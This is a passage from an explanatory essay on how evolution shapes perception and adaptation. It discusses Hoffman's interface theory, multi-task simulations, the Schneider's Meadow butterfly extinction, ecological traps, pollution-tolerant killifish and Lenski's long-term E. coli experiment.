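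Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a draft that Hoffman co-wrote, turned the theory into a theorem about two strategies for choosing. Animals using either strategy have the same senses and know how common each state of the world is, how likely it is to produce a given sensation, and how much fitness it brings. An animal using the "Truth" strategy works out the most probable cause of each sensation, then chooses the sensation for which that cause brings the most fitness. An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the fitness of all the possible causes of each sensation, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

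Their example has three foods and two sensations, which can be thought of as a sweet and a sour smell.

| Food | Share of all food | Chance of smelling sweet | Chance of smelling sour | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

By Bayes' theorem, a sweet smell comes from A, B and C with probabilities 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, and a sour smell with probabilities 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15. The Truth animal therefore takes sweet food to be B and sour food to be C, and chooses sweet because B is worth 4 and C is worth 3. Its average gain is (20 + 36 + 9)/13 = 5. Sour food is worth (60 + 12 + 27)/15 = 6.6 on average, because it is sometimes the very nourishing A, so the Fitness-only animal chooses sour.

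The theorem extends this to a contest in which two animals take turns choosing territories. If n is the number of possible sensations, then over all possible fitness functions and all prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least

(n − 3)/(n − 1)

With 11 sensations this is 0.8, and with 101 it is 0.98. With three or fewer it guarantees nothing.

Most of the proof follows from the definition of Fitness-only. It picks the sensation with the highest expected fitness, so Truth can't pick a better one. If the two strategies choose different territories, Fitness-only does better against either kind of opponent and eventually drives Truth to extinction. Fitness-only can fail to dominate only if both choose the same territory. Prakash and colleagues put the chance of this at 2/(n − 1), by dividing the n possible coincidences by the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of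 territories.

That last count is doubtful because it covers only pairs of different territories, which leaves out the coincidences. With two sensations, it gives a coincidence a "probability" of 2. If the two strategies chose independently and at random, they would coincide with probability 1/n, which is smaller than 2/(n − 1), so the conclusion would still hold. But the strategies don't choose independently, because both use the same fitness function. Where states that cause the same sensation also have similar fitness, the most likely state is worth about as much as the average one, and the two strategies will usually agree. The theorem avoids this problem by averaging over every possible fitness function, and almost all of those vary sharply between similar states. The no-free-lunch theorems get their generality from the same kind of average.

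A bigger difficulty is that the Fitness-only animal uses more of the truth than the Truth animal does. It needs accurate probabilities for all three foods to arrive at 6.6, while the Truth animal, which is the careful animal from Stich's example, acts on its best guess and ignores the stakes. Prakash and colleagues reply that they had to put both strategies in a common framework to compare them, and that they reject that framework, in which perception is an inference about the objective world. The abstract of the journal version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), makes the result conditional on the framework. Even so, a proof that averaging over the possibilities beats acting on the best guess gives little support to the idea that space is an icon.

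Prakash and colleagues also say that the theorem covers changing fitness functions, because both strategies face the same function at any moment. This is correct only if both animals know the new function immediately. Suppose a blight makes food A worthless. Sweet food is now worth (0 + 36 + 9)/13 = 3.5 on average and sour food (0 + 12 + 27)/15 = 2.6. The Truth animal still chooses sweet, which is now the better choice. A Fitness-only animal that recalculates will switch to sweet, but one that inherited a taste for sour food will keep eating it.

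### The frog and the salty pools

In the theorem, both animals have the same senses, whereas the interface theory is mainly about which senses evolve. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the theory with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose four equally common kinds of pool contain 0, 5, 10 and 15 grams of salt per litre and are worth 2, 8, 8 and 2 points of fitness, respectively, as places to lay eggs.

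A frog that can see only two colours might see the 5- and 10-gram pools as green and the other two as red. It lays in green pools and scores 8, the maximum. Another frog sees the two fresher pools as green and the two saltier ones as red. Its colours follow the order of salinity, but each colour covers one good kind of pool and one bad kind, so it scores only 5 whichever colour it chooses. With a single task and only two colours, a frog does better if its colours separate good pools from bad ones than if they follow salinity.

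Barton Anderson objected in 2015 that such a frog could not look after itself. *Between Interface and Truth* (Dalla Riva, 2026), a preprint, summarises his point that an animal perceiving only how good its situation is cannot tell in which direction to change it. If the frog's own body needs more salt, it can tell from seeing red that a pool is bad for eggs, but not whether the water is fresher or saltier. Animals correct such imbalances throughout their lives, and to do so they need a perception that increases with the amount of salt. Anderson accepted that fitness shapes perception but complained that Hoffman had considered adaptation only over generations.

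Berke and colleagues mention several objections to the interface theory, including Jonathan Cohen's that it mischaracterises what it means for a perception to be veridical, or true to the world. Whether a perception is accurate depends on what it represents. If green means "about 7 grams of salt", the egg-laying frog is often wrong, but if green means "good for eggs", the frog is right every time and just has no information about salt. Hoffman can conclude that the frog sees falsely only on the first reading, or something like it.

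### Adding goals

Hoffman and Singh asked whether perception would become more accurate if it had to serve several fitness functions. They saw no reason in principle why it should, but left the question open pending detailed models.

Berke and colleagues built a simulation like Hoffman's, with resources numbered 1 to 11 and agents that saw each resource as either red or green. A payoff function assigned a value to each resource, usually highest somewhere in the middle of the range. Each agent played 100 rounds, and the payoff function could change between rounds while the agent's colours stayed fixed. In each round the agent worked out which colour was worth more on average under the current payoff function and took a resource of that colour. Agents left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each of the 11 colour assignments had a 0.1 per cent chance of switching in an offspring.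 Each population had 1,000 agents and evolved for 1,500 generations.

The researchers called an agent's colours veridical if they preserved the order of the resources, for example if 1 to 5 were red and 6 to 11 were green. About 1 per cent of all possible colour schemes meet this condition. With one payoff function, 8 per cent of the simulations ended with a veridical scheme as the most common one. This rose to 12 per cent with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000.

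Even two tasks can be enough for perception to become accurate in this sense. In a second set of simulations, Berke and colleagues used only two payoff functions and varied how much they overlapped. When the functions were almost identical, about 90 per cent of the simulations ended with a scheme tuned to payoff. When they overlapped by half, 91 per cent of the simulations ended with a veridical scheme, and when they overlapped by only about a tenth, all the simulations did.

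With 2,000 functions, 82 per cent of the agents split the resources as evenly as possible, into five and six. They could only tell less from more, so "veridical" is a generous description of their perception. The result also depends on similar resources having similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues expect veridical schemes to have no advantage if payoffs vary erratically from one resource to the next, though they reasonably add that an animal would then have no use for perceiving the resource's quantity.

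One detail of the design matters for changed environments. A generation made only 100 choices, so with 2,000 payoff functions it met at most a twentieth of them, and most of these were different from the ones its parents had met. The even split thus did well on tasks that were new to each generation. They were new tasks of a familiar kind, however, since all the functions came from the same smooth family. (Biologists have also simulated evolution towards new targets directly.)

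The argument holds only if perception stays fixed while goals change. If pools looked different to a hungry frog and to one about to lay eggs, their colours could be distorted differently for each task. Human vision seems to be at least partly fixed. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists still disagree about how far perception is fixed in general, so they make their conclusion conditional. They also accept that the interface theory may be right about an animal with very few goals, and suggest the dung beetle as an example.

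### Which differences an encoding has to keep

Dalla Riva's preprint supplies the mathematics that Hoffman and Singh had asked for. An encoding is a fixed assignment of a percept, such as a colour, to each state of the world. A task gives each state a value, and tasks carry weights according to how often they arise and how much they matter. The distance between two states v and w is

σ²(v, w) = average over tasks of (value of v − value of w)²

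If this is greater than zero, some task that matters has different payoffs in the two states, and an optimal encoding must give them different percepts if it has enough percepts. If it is zero, the encoding may merge the two states without lowering any payoff. Dalla Riva calls this the separation condition, and calls an encoding ecologically veridical if it keeps all the required differences.

In Berke and colleagues' version, the frog also eats fly larvae. In this example, the best larvae live in fresh water, and the pools with 0, 5, 10 and 15 grams are worth 9, 1, 1 and 1 for feeding. If egg-laying and feeding have equal weight, the distance between the 0- and 15-gram pools is (0² + 8²)/2 = 32, whereas it was zero for egg-laying alone. The distance between the 5- and 10-gram pools is still zero, because they are equally good for eggs and equally poor for food.

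An encoding's expected error is the average variance of the task values among states that share a percept. The egg-laying frog's error was zero when egg-laying was the only task. With food as a second task, the pools that look green still add no error. The pools that look red have equal values for eggs, but their food values of 9 and 1 have a variance of 16. Averaging over the two tasks reduces this to 8, and because only half of all pools look red, the expected error is 4.

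The table shows what each frog scores if it always goes to the better colour for its current task but can't choose among pools of the same colour.

| Pools that look alike | Eggs | Food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10; 0 and 15 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| 0 alone; 5, 10 and 15 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 0 and 5; 10 and 15 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 alone; 5 and 10; 15 alone | 8 | 9 | 17 |

The frog in the first row is perfect at egg-laying but loses almost half of the available food, because it cannot tell the freshest pools from the saltiest. Three colours are enough for both tasks, and a fourth would add nothing. If the frog can have only two, the second row is best when the tasks matter equally, but the first is better once egg-laying matters more than twice as much as feeding. Dalla Riva proves that new tasks can only add to the differences an encoding needs to keep. New tasks don't give the animal more percepts,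 so it may have to give up one distinction to gain another.

He treats the interface theory as the case of a single task. But in his model, with a single task, an encoding that separates every state makes no more errors than one tuned to fitness. The two do equally well unless the extra percepts need more resources or mutation happens to favour one encoding. The frog that sees value beats the frog that sees salt only because each has just two colours.

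Dalla Riva uses the Price equation to show that selection reduces the average error, and a model with mutation to find where the population ends up. The population reaches the best encoding that mutations can lead to, which may not be the best one possible. In his simulations, 500 agents had 11 states to perceive and enough percepts for all of them. When the tasks made every pair of states clearly different in value, about 63 per cent of the agents ended up distinguishing all 11. When some pairs differed only slightly in value, hardly any did, because mutation blurred those distinctions faster than selection could restore them. Yet average errors were low in both cases, and if anything slightly higher where perception was more accurate. Judging by performance, an observer could easily have picked the wrong population as the more accurate one.

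The model assumes that fitness falls steadily as errors in estimating values increase. Real selection acts on what an animal does, so a difference in value that never changes a choice would not need a separate percept. Both studies also use "veridical" in a weak sense. Dalla Riva requires different percepts for different states but lets them come in any order, while Berke and colleagues require the right order but allow only two percepts. Hoffman could accept both results, because he compares percepts to desktop icons, which can differ for every file without resembling the files. The results do show that an animal with many goals needs percepts that track a great many real differences.

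### When the tasks change

The three-colour frog is as well adapted to its two tasks as any frog could be. Suppose that a mould begins to kill all eggs in pools with 10 grams of salt, while those in pools with 5 grams remain safe. The two kinds of pool still look the same to the frog, so its average egg-laying score falls from 8 to 4, and it cannot learn to choose between them by colour. A frog that saw a fourth colour would still score 8. Before the mould arrived, selection had not favoured the fourth colour, just as wet years had not favoured the hardier strain of plant. If seeing a fourth colour had reduced the frog's fitness even slightly, selection would have removed it.

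A different change would do the three-colour frog much less harm. If the best larvae moved from the freshest pools to the saltiest, the frog could already see which pools were saltiest and would only have to start visiting them. The two-colour frog that evolved for egg-laying could not find them reliably, even after learning everything its eyes allowed. Accurate perception therefore protects a survivor against changes that call for distinctions its ancestors also needed. Berke and colleagues give the example of someone replacing a standing desk's broken leg with a tree branch. No ancestor had such a desk, but judging whether the branch is long, straight and strong enough takes much the same eyesight as choosing a fence post.

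To benefit from seeing the difference, the frog also has to change its behaviour. The agents in Berke and colleagues' simulations always have access to the current payoffs, and Dalla Riva's model lets the response to each percept vary freely from task to task. A frog that inherits the rule "eat where the water looks fresh" will keep visiting the freshest pools after the larvae have left, even if it can tell all four kinds of pool apart perfectly.

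## Wild populations whose environment changed

### The butterflies of Schneider's Meadow

An inherited rule much like the frog's probably wiped out a butterfly population in Nevada. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) traces the population from the early 1980s to its extinction in about 2008.

The Edith's checkerspot butterfly lived around the edge of Schneider's Meadow, a damp cattle pasture in Carson City surrounded by dry scrub and pine forest. It has one generation a year. Females lay their eggs in clutches on a plant, where the young caterpillars feed until they are big enough to go dormant for the months before the next spring. Their survival therefore depends heavily on which plant their mother chose.

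The traditional choice was *Collinsia parviflora*, or collinsia, a small native annual that often withers before the caterpillars are ready. A female can lay more eggs if she feeds for longer as a caterpillar in spring, but she then lays them later, and more of her young starve. Selection had favoured laying many eggs late, even though many caterpillars starved every year.

Narrow-leaved plantain, a European weed, came to the United States in hay and probably reached Nevada more than 100 years ago, according to the University of Plymouth, where both researchers worked. Caterpillars grow about 18 per cent more slowly on plantain, but the plant stays green as long as they need it.

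The researchers compared the two plants by setting females on randomly chosen plants in the meadow and letting them lay eggs, or by using a fine brush to place newly hatched caterpillars in groups of 20 to 35. They later checked which groups had survived.

| Year | Period covered | Groups surviving on collinsia | Groups surviving on plantain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Egg-laying to second caterpillar stage | 33% | 70% |
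| 1982 | Egg-laying to second caterpillar stage | 17% | 55% |
| 1985 | First ten days after hatching | 62% | 84% |
| 1986 | Egg-laying to second caterpillar stage | 29% | 80% |

The butterflies could benefit from plantain without first adapting to it. Caterpillars from nearby populations that had never encountered the plant survived on it as well as the local ones did. No females in those populations preferred plantain, but about 20 per cent accepted both plants equally.

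To test a female's preference, a researcher placed her on each plant in turn. A female that accepts a plant curls her abdomen and extends her egg-laying organ. The researcher took her off the plant before she could lay. Females become less choosy the longer they go without laying, so one that accepted plantain and then rejected collinsia must have preferred plantain. The heritability of this preference was about 0.9, meaning genetic differences accounted for roughly nine tenths of the variation among females.

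In 1982 about 7 per cent of the females preferred plantain. By 1990 about half did, and in 2005 and 2007 every female tested did. The change was at least partly genetic. When researchers raised the offspring of 1983 and 1990 butterflies on collinsia in the laboratory, the 1990 offspring had a significantly stronger preference for plantain.

This is very fast evolution. If daughters simply inherited their mothers' preference, females that preferred plantain would have to leave about 38 per cent more descendants per generation than the rest for their share to rise from 7 to 50 per cent in eight generations. Measured differences in individual caterpillars' survival were about that large or larger. In 1982, for example, 24 per cent survived on plantain and 4 per cent on collinsia.

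Singer, Parmesan and a colleague warned in 1993 that the butterflies might come to depend on the ranching, which people could change faster than butterflies could evolve. In late 2005 the owners sold the meadow and the cattle left. Grass grew up around the plantains, and by March 2007 taller vegetation surrounded 96 per cent of them, compared with less than 10 per cent in 2005. Edith's checkerspot needs warmth, and its caterpillars bask on bare ground. The air where eggs would sit was 13.4°C warmer than the air a metre up on exposed plantains, but only 6.0°C warmer on overgrown ones. The grass also made the plantains hard to find. Searches in 2008, 2009, 2010 and 2012 found no eggs, caterpillars or adults.

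The conditions that killed the population lasted less than three years. The grass thinned out again in 2008, when it had used up the nutrients that ranching had left in the soil.

In 2014 the researchers found nine webs of young caterpillars in the meadow, all on collinsia. The nearest known population was almost 38 kilometres away, and in an earlier study, butterflies of a related subspecies had spread at most 4.5 kilometres in ten years. A fire in 2012 had made the collinsia at the distant site larger and longer-lived, and the butterflies had multiplied, so they were a plausible source. Singer writes in *A poison'd chalice tale* that he had gone to the meadow only to confirm the extinction, and that the butterflies' return horrified him because it seemed to spoil the story.

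### Two other diets

Most of the collinsia grew in dry sagebrush around the meadow, where little grass came up after the cattle left. Singer and Parmesan think the population would probably have survived if the butterflies had still laid some of their eggs there, as they had until 2002.

A population that had never adopted plantain might have died out earlier. In January 1988 the area had record cold without the usual snow cover. That year the researchers found only four groups of eggs or caterpillars in 20,000 square metres, compared with 34 groups in 70 square metres in 1982. The remaining butterflies were laying in a small, sheltered, south-facing area that had no collinsia. Singer and Parmesan caution that the adults of 1988 may have grown up on collinsia elsewhere and come to the sheltered area for nectar. The University of Plymouth's summary mentions only that the butterflies would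 most likely have survived if they had not evolved so rapidly, which makes staying with the old plant look safer than it was.

The preference for plantain was useful in most years, possibly essential in 1988 and fatal in about 2007. For two decades the population used both plants. Continuing to use both would have been a good hedge against either disaster, but selection did not maintain the mixture. Eggs on plantain did better, and the habit of laying on collinsia disappeared, much as the generalist plants became rarer during a run of wet years.

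The evidence for the rapid evolution is strong, although the people testing the butterflies' preferences knew which year it was. The cause of the extinction is less certain. No one placed caterpillars on collinsia in 2007 to see whether they would live, and Singer and Parmesan took the temperatures in 2015, long after the butterflies had died out. They blame the cooling partly by analogy with other butterflies. The best analogy is the large blue, which disappeared from Britain after a disease killed the rabbits that kept its grassland short. Conservationists successfully reintroduced it once they had restored grazing and the ground had warmed up.

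### Ecological and evolutionary traps

Animals usually have to choose a home, a mate or a meal before they can know how the choice will turn out, so they rely on cues that went with good outcomes in the past. Turtles that hatch on a beach at night, for example, head for the light of the open horizon, which used to lead them to the sea. Lights from buildings behind the beach can draw the hatchlings inland, where they are unlikely to survive.

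Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when behaviour shaped by past selection lowers survival or reproduction after the environment has changed. An ecological trap is an evolutionary trap in which the behaviour is habitat choice. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, distinguish severe traps, in which animals prefer the worse habitat, from equal-preference traps, in which they cannot tell it from a better one. Either kind can arise when the cue animals use to choose habitat becomes stronger, when the habitat gets worse while the cue stays the same, or when both the cue strengthens and the habitat worsens.

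For grebes on Polish carp farms, the amount of food in spring is a cue that can fail within a single season. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* describes two kinds of pond. Farmers stock some with larvae about 3 millimetres long, which are useless to a grebe in spring but grow into plentiful food by the time there are chicks to feed. They stock others with older carp, some of them small enough for an adult grebe to eat when it is choosing a territory. By the time the chicks hatch, those fish are too big for them to eat and have depleted the other prey. A grebe that settles where food is most plentiful in spring will therefore often raise few young.

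Biologists have tested the mechanism most directly in mayflies, which must lay their eggs in water. Mayflies find water by its reflected light, which is horizontally polarised (its waves vibrate mostly from side to side). Some asphalt polarises light in the same way and more evenly. In field experiments published in 1998, Kriska and colleagues showed that a road can attract mayflies more strongly than a stream does, and all the eggs laid on it die. Dragonflies are drawn to pools of crude oil for the same reason, even when water is nearby, and get stuck. Before people built roads, little in a mayfly's surroundings looked like water but wasn't, so selection didn't favour mayflies that could tell the difference.

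Singer and Parmesan say that their butterflies do not fit the published definitions of either trap, because plantain was the better plant when the butterflies started using it. But the last generation seems to fit the broad definition, since its females chose overgrown plantains when exposed collinsia grew nearby.

Few claimed ecological traps have been well demonstrated. Robertson and Hutto examined 45 papers that biologists had presented or cited as evidence of traps. They required evidence that the animals preferred the habitat or liked it as much as another, that survival or breeding differed between habitats, and that the animals did worse in the one they chose. Only five papers met all three conditions, and only three of those replicated their observations. Eighteen inferred preference from crowding, which is unreliable because dominant animals may have driven the rest out of better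 habitat. Five used artificial nests, which can show where predators strike but not where a bird would have chosen to nest. Robertson and Hutto conclude that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both.

Stinson and Pejchar (2017) reviewed research on birds and introduced plants and found evidence of traps in 39 per cent of the articles that had looked for them. That figure is weak evidence of how many introduced plants are traps, because researchers don't choose their sites at random.

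A trap can harm individuals without destroying the population. According to *When Good Animals Love Bad Habitats*, theory predicts local extinction under most circumstances, but the evidence at the time was largely anecdotal. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modelled populations connected by migration and found that traps did the most damage when they were very attractive, greatly reduced fitness and made up a large part of the habitat. Robertson and Hutto point out that a small trap may last a long time, because too few animals fall into it for selection to change the behaviour of the whole population.

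### Killifish in polluted harbours

Atlantic killifish, small fish of the salt marshes along the east coast of North America, seem to thrive in some of the most contaminated estuaries in the United States, where biologists did not expect them to survive. *When evolution is the solution to pollution* (Whitehead, Clark and colleagues, 2017) reviews research on four of these estuaries: New Bedford Harbor in Massachusetts, Bridgeport in Connecticut, Newark in New Jersey and the Elizabeth River in Virginia. From the 1940s to the 1970s, factories discharged waste into New Bedford Harbor that contained PCBs, a group of toxic and very persistent industrial chemicals. The concentration of PCBs in parts of the sediment is more than 10,000 times the level that biologists associate with probable harm.

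Researchers bred fish from each site in the laboratory and exposed the young to one of the most toxic PCBs. The lethal dose was 576 to more than 8,333 times as high as for fish from cleaner water, depending on the site. Animals can sometimes become accustomed to a poison during their lives, so the researchers also bred a second generation. At three of the sites, the grandchildren of wild fish were about as tolerant as the children, which suggests that the tolerance was inherited. At Bridgeport, the grandchildren were somewhat less tolerant.

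In ordinary killifish embryos, these chemicals bind to a protein called the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, which then switches on many genes. In badly affected embryos the heart develops as a thin tube that can hardly pump blood. In tolerant fish, the same genes respond strongly only at doses 100 to 1,000 times higher. Tolerant fish still take in the poison. *Differential DNA methylation and metabolite profiling of Atlantic killifish* cites a measurement that found 682 times as much PCB in New Bedford fish as in fish from a nearby clean creek.

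Tolerance evolved in several places, and researchers compared each with cleaner water nearby. Across many other sites, the fish tended to be more tolerant where the sediment contained more PCBs. Together, these findings make a stronger case for adaptation than evidence from one harbour would.

### Why the fish survived and the butterflies did not

Whitehead and colleagues emphasise the large size of killifish populations and their exceptional genetic diversity. *Evolutionary responses of marine organisms to urbanized seascapes* adds that the variants behind the tolerance probably existed before the pollution. If so, the survival of fish carrying them in clean water gave no sign of how useful the variants would become, as with the hardier strain of plant before the first dry year.

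A large population is more likely than a small one to already contain individuals that can survive a new poison. Suppose that one fish in 10,000 carries a protective variant. An estuary with a million fish would have about 100 carriers, but a pond with 1,000 fish would have a 90 per cent chance of having none. Without carriers, the pond's fish would die out unless a suitable mutation arose in time.

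The speed of the change also matters. Suppose the carriers in the estuary double every generation. If the poison halves the number of ordinary fish each generation, the total never falls below about 20,000. If it removes 99 per cent of them each generation, the total drops to about 500 after two generations, and a hard winter could then kill the rest before the carriers have multiplied.

The butterflies had evolved quickly before, but now they had only one or two generations to respond. They were also isolated, and twenty-five years of successful adaptation had used up most or all of the variation they needed in plant preference. The tests may have missed a few females that preferred collinsia, but in 2007 the researchers found no caterpillars on it.

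Whitehead and colleagues expect few other vertebrates to match the killifish. They find it ironic that the species people try to poison, such as insects and weeds, tend to evolve resistance, while the species people want to keep tend to decline. Pests have huge populations and short generations, and a pesticide usually attacks one target in the body, so one or two mutations may be enough. Industrial waste is a mixture that causes several kinds of damage, so surviving it may require many changes at once. The killifish may have been lucky to need fewer changes, since Miller, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Independently evolved pollution resistance in four killifish populations*, attribute most of the resistance to a few variants with large effects.

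Whitehead and colleagues warn that a gene with a large effect on tolerance often harms other traits. If that is true here, cleaning up the harbour could put the tolerant fish at a disadvantage.

A population can also do well for years in a place it is badly adapted to. Singer and Parmesan (2019), in *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host*, describe Edith's checkerspots at Rabbit Meadow in California, which traditionally laid their eggs on a lousewort that lives off the roots of conifers. From about 1967 loggers cleared patches of forest, which killed the lousewort there. The fires they set afterwards made the local species of collinsia live longer. By the mid-1980s the butterflies had colonised all the larger clearings, where they survived better than in the forest.

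They were nonetheless bad at using collinsia. They kept landing on a plant that looked like lousewort, and they laid about 50 eggs at a time, while populations adapted to collinsia lay five to seven. They also preferred withering plants to blooming ones, which did little harm while the plants lived long enough. As the effect of the fires wore off, the share of caterpillar groups that died because their plant died rose from about 12 per cent in the mid-1980s to 61 per cent in 2002 and 2003.

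By then the butterflies had abandoned the clearings. To find out why, the researchers brought in females from Tamarack Ridge, 60 kilometres away, where butterflies are adapted to collinsia. In the clearings, the imported females' young survived better than those of local females on either plant. The clearings were still good habitat for a butterfly that chose the right collinsia plants. A better-adapted population might therefore have stayed at Rabbit Meadow, but at Schneider's Meadow better adaptation to plantain would not have helped. Singer and Parmesan conclude that evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce variation that helps it adapt, matters more for persistence than being well adapted to any one plant.

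### The limits of field evidence

The killifish drew attention because their survival was unexpected. New Bedford Harbor has fewer species than cleaner estuaries, and nobody can measure the tolerance of populations that disappeared before anyone studied them. Counting successful adaptations only among living populations therefore makes adaptation look more common than it is.

Research on traps has the opposite bias, because biologists are more likely to investigate a road covered in dying mayflies than a small mistake that results in the loss of a few eggs. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* points out that animals also err by avoiding new places that are safe but look dangerous. These errors are easy to miss because they leave no bodies. The change of diet at Schneider's Meadow is one of six that Singer and his colleagues have seen in Edith's checkerspot over 50 years,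 and he called it a poisoned chalice because of how it ended.

Field biologists also rarely have a proper control. The cattle left the whole of Schneider's Meadow at once, so there was no grazed half to show whether the butterflies would have died out anyway from some other cause. Even if half had stayed grazed, the comparison would have been limited to one meadow, with no replicates. Biologists who work with microbes can start dozens of populations from the same ancestor, change the conditions for some of them and count how many die out.

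## Laboratory and simulated evolution in constant and changing environments

### Twelve flasks of glucose

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain, and their descendants are still evolving. Every day researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before they run out of food. That takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings a day, and the populations have now passed 75,000 generations. Researchers have frozen samples along the way, which they can revive to make a population compete directly against its own ancestor.

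Lenski made the environment as constant and simple as he could. A small amount of glucose is the only food in the medium that the ancestor can use. Lenski explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that in a richer medium or a denser culture, some bacteria might have started living on others' waste products. A variant's fitness would then have depended on which other variants shared its flask. He used 12 populations to see how far evolution repeats itself when the starting point and the conditions are the same.

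All 12 populations became much better at living on glucose. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, put the gain in competitive fitness at about 70 per cent after 20,000 generations. Most of the gain came early. Cooper (2000) reports, in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, a dissertation from Lenski's laboratory, that the rate of improvement fell to almost a thirtieth of its initial value after the first 1,000 generations. Survival does show usefulness here, at least in the flask. The populations had no use for other sugars during that time, so they are also a test of what happens to abilities that are not under selection.

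### Trade-offs and disuse

A population can lose an unused ability in two ways. One is a trade-off, or antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a mutation spreads because it helps in the current environment but does harm in another. The other is decay, or mutation accumulation. Mutations that damage an unused gene have no effect in the current environment, so selection does not remove them, and some spread through the whole population by drift. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) gives the example of blind cavefish. Their ancestors' eyes may have been a liability in the dark, or they may have degenerated because selection no longer removed the mutations that damaged them.

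If losses come from trade-offs, a population that adapts to one environment must become worse in others. Losses from decay depend on time and the mutation rate, so a population can at first adapt without losing anything.

The speed of decay can be estimated from the mutation rate. If each genome acquires an average of u new neutral mutations per generation, a population with N copies of the genome acquires N × u. Each mutation has a 1/N chance of spreading through the whole population, so neutral mutations take over at a rate of u per generation, whatever the population's size. Cooper puts u at about 0.001 for the ancestor of Lenski's bacteria, which gives about 20 mutations in 20,000 generations. Spread over more than 4,000 genes, these are too few to ruin many abilities. But some of the populations lost part of the machinery that repairs DNA and became mutators, which mutate about 100 times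 as often. Decay should be about 100 times as fast in those populations.

Vaughn Cooper and Lenski published the first test in *Nature* in 2000. They tested the bacteria on plastic plates in which each well held a different food and a dye that changed colour as the cells respired. Over 20,000 generations, the bacteria's overall performance on 95 foods declined. Most of the losses came early, when useful mutations were spreading fastest, and many populations lost the same functions. The three populations that were mutators by then had not lost significantly more than the others. Cooper and Lenski concluded that trade-offs were mainly responsible for the losses.

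Two other findings supported them. *Mechanisms Causing Rapid and Parallel Losses of Ribose Catabolism in Evolving Populations* (Cooper, Schneider and colleagues, 2001) reported that all 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. A mobile piece of DNA next to the ribose genes made cells unusually likely to delete them, and cells without these genes grew slightly better on glucose. The bacteria also came to grow more slowly than their ancestor in extreme heat and cold. *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations* (Cooper, Bennett and Lenski, 2001) found that this decline was no greater in the mutators, which again points to a trade-off.

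### A second measurement

Leiby and Marx repeated the respiration tests and got much the same declines, even on glucose, the one food on which the bacteria had certainly improved. One population had evolved the ability to eat citrate, a chemical in the medium, yet its reading on citrate was no different from those of populations that could not eat it. Leiby and Marx concluded that the evolved bacteria had become worse at changing the colour of the dye, whatever food they were given.

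They therefore measured growth directly, in shaken wells with the same basic medium as Lenski's flasks. The table gives the number of cases in which an evolved strain grew faster or slower than the ancestor on a particular food.

| Strains | Faster, 20,000 generations | Slower, 20,000 generations | Faster, 50,000 generations | Slower, 50,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 118 | 58 | 80 | 52 |
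| Mutators | 47 | 41 | 39 | 115 |
| All | 165 | 99 | 119 | 167 |

After 20,000 generations on glucose, the bacteria had improved on other foods more often than they had declined, even though Leiby and Marx had mostly chosen foods on which the respiration tests had shown losses. By 50,000 generations, declines outnumbered gains, but only because of the mutators, which grew more slowly than the ancestor in three quarters of cases. Ordinary strains still grew faster than the ancestor in about 60 per cent of cases.

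A further experiment suggested that the mutators had declined because their proteins had become less stable. Random mutations often have this effect, and unstable proteins tend to work better at lower temperatures, so Leiby and Marx grew the bacteria at 30°C instead of the 37°C at which they had evolved. Mutators grew again in 35 of the 61 cases in which they had completely lost the ability to grow on a food, compared with only 6 of 23 cases for ordinary strains. Mutators from generation 20,000 showed no such pattern, so the damage came from mutations that had built up since then and not from the repair defect itself.

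Discussing these results in 2014, Cooper accepted that the respiration tests were a poor guide to growth and that there had been fewer trade-offs than he had thought. He sees both trade-offs and decay at work. Ribose remains a good example of a trade-off, but adapting to glucose seems to have done little to reduce the bacteria's growth on most of the other foods, and decay took 25 years to become obvious.

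The bacteria improved on foods that nobody had given them, probably in part because some mutations helped with life in a flask in general. The flasks also contained acetate, which Lenski had not added but which *E. coli* releases as it grows. After 50,000 generations, the populations released about twice as much of it as the ancestor had. Acetate was also the food on which the bacteria had improved most consistently by 20,000 generations. In one population, a type that grows quickly on glucose tends to burst once the glucose runs out, and a second type has lived on the remains for more than 40,000 generations. The bacteria had changed their own surroundings, as Lewontin's beavers do, even though the experiment was designed to prevent this.

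### How a high mutation rate spreads

By 50,000 generations, six of the 12 populations had become mutators. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so a mutator's fitness is about 1 per cent lower than that of an otherwise identical cell. LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates*, a page on the experiment's website, explains how mutators could take over anyway.

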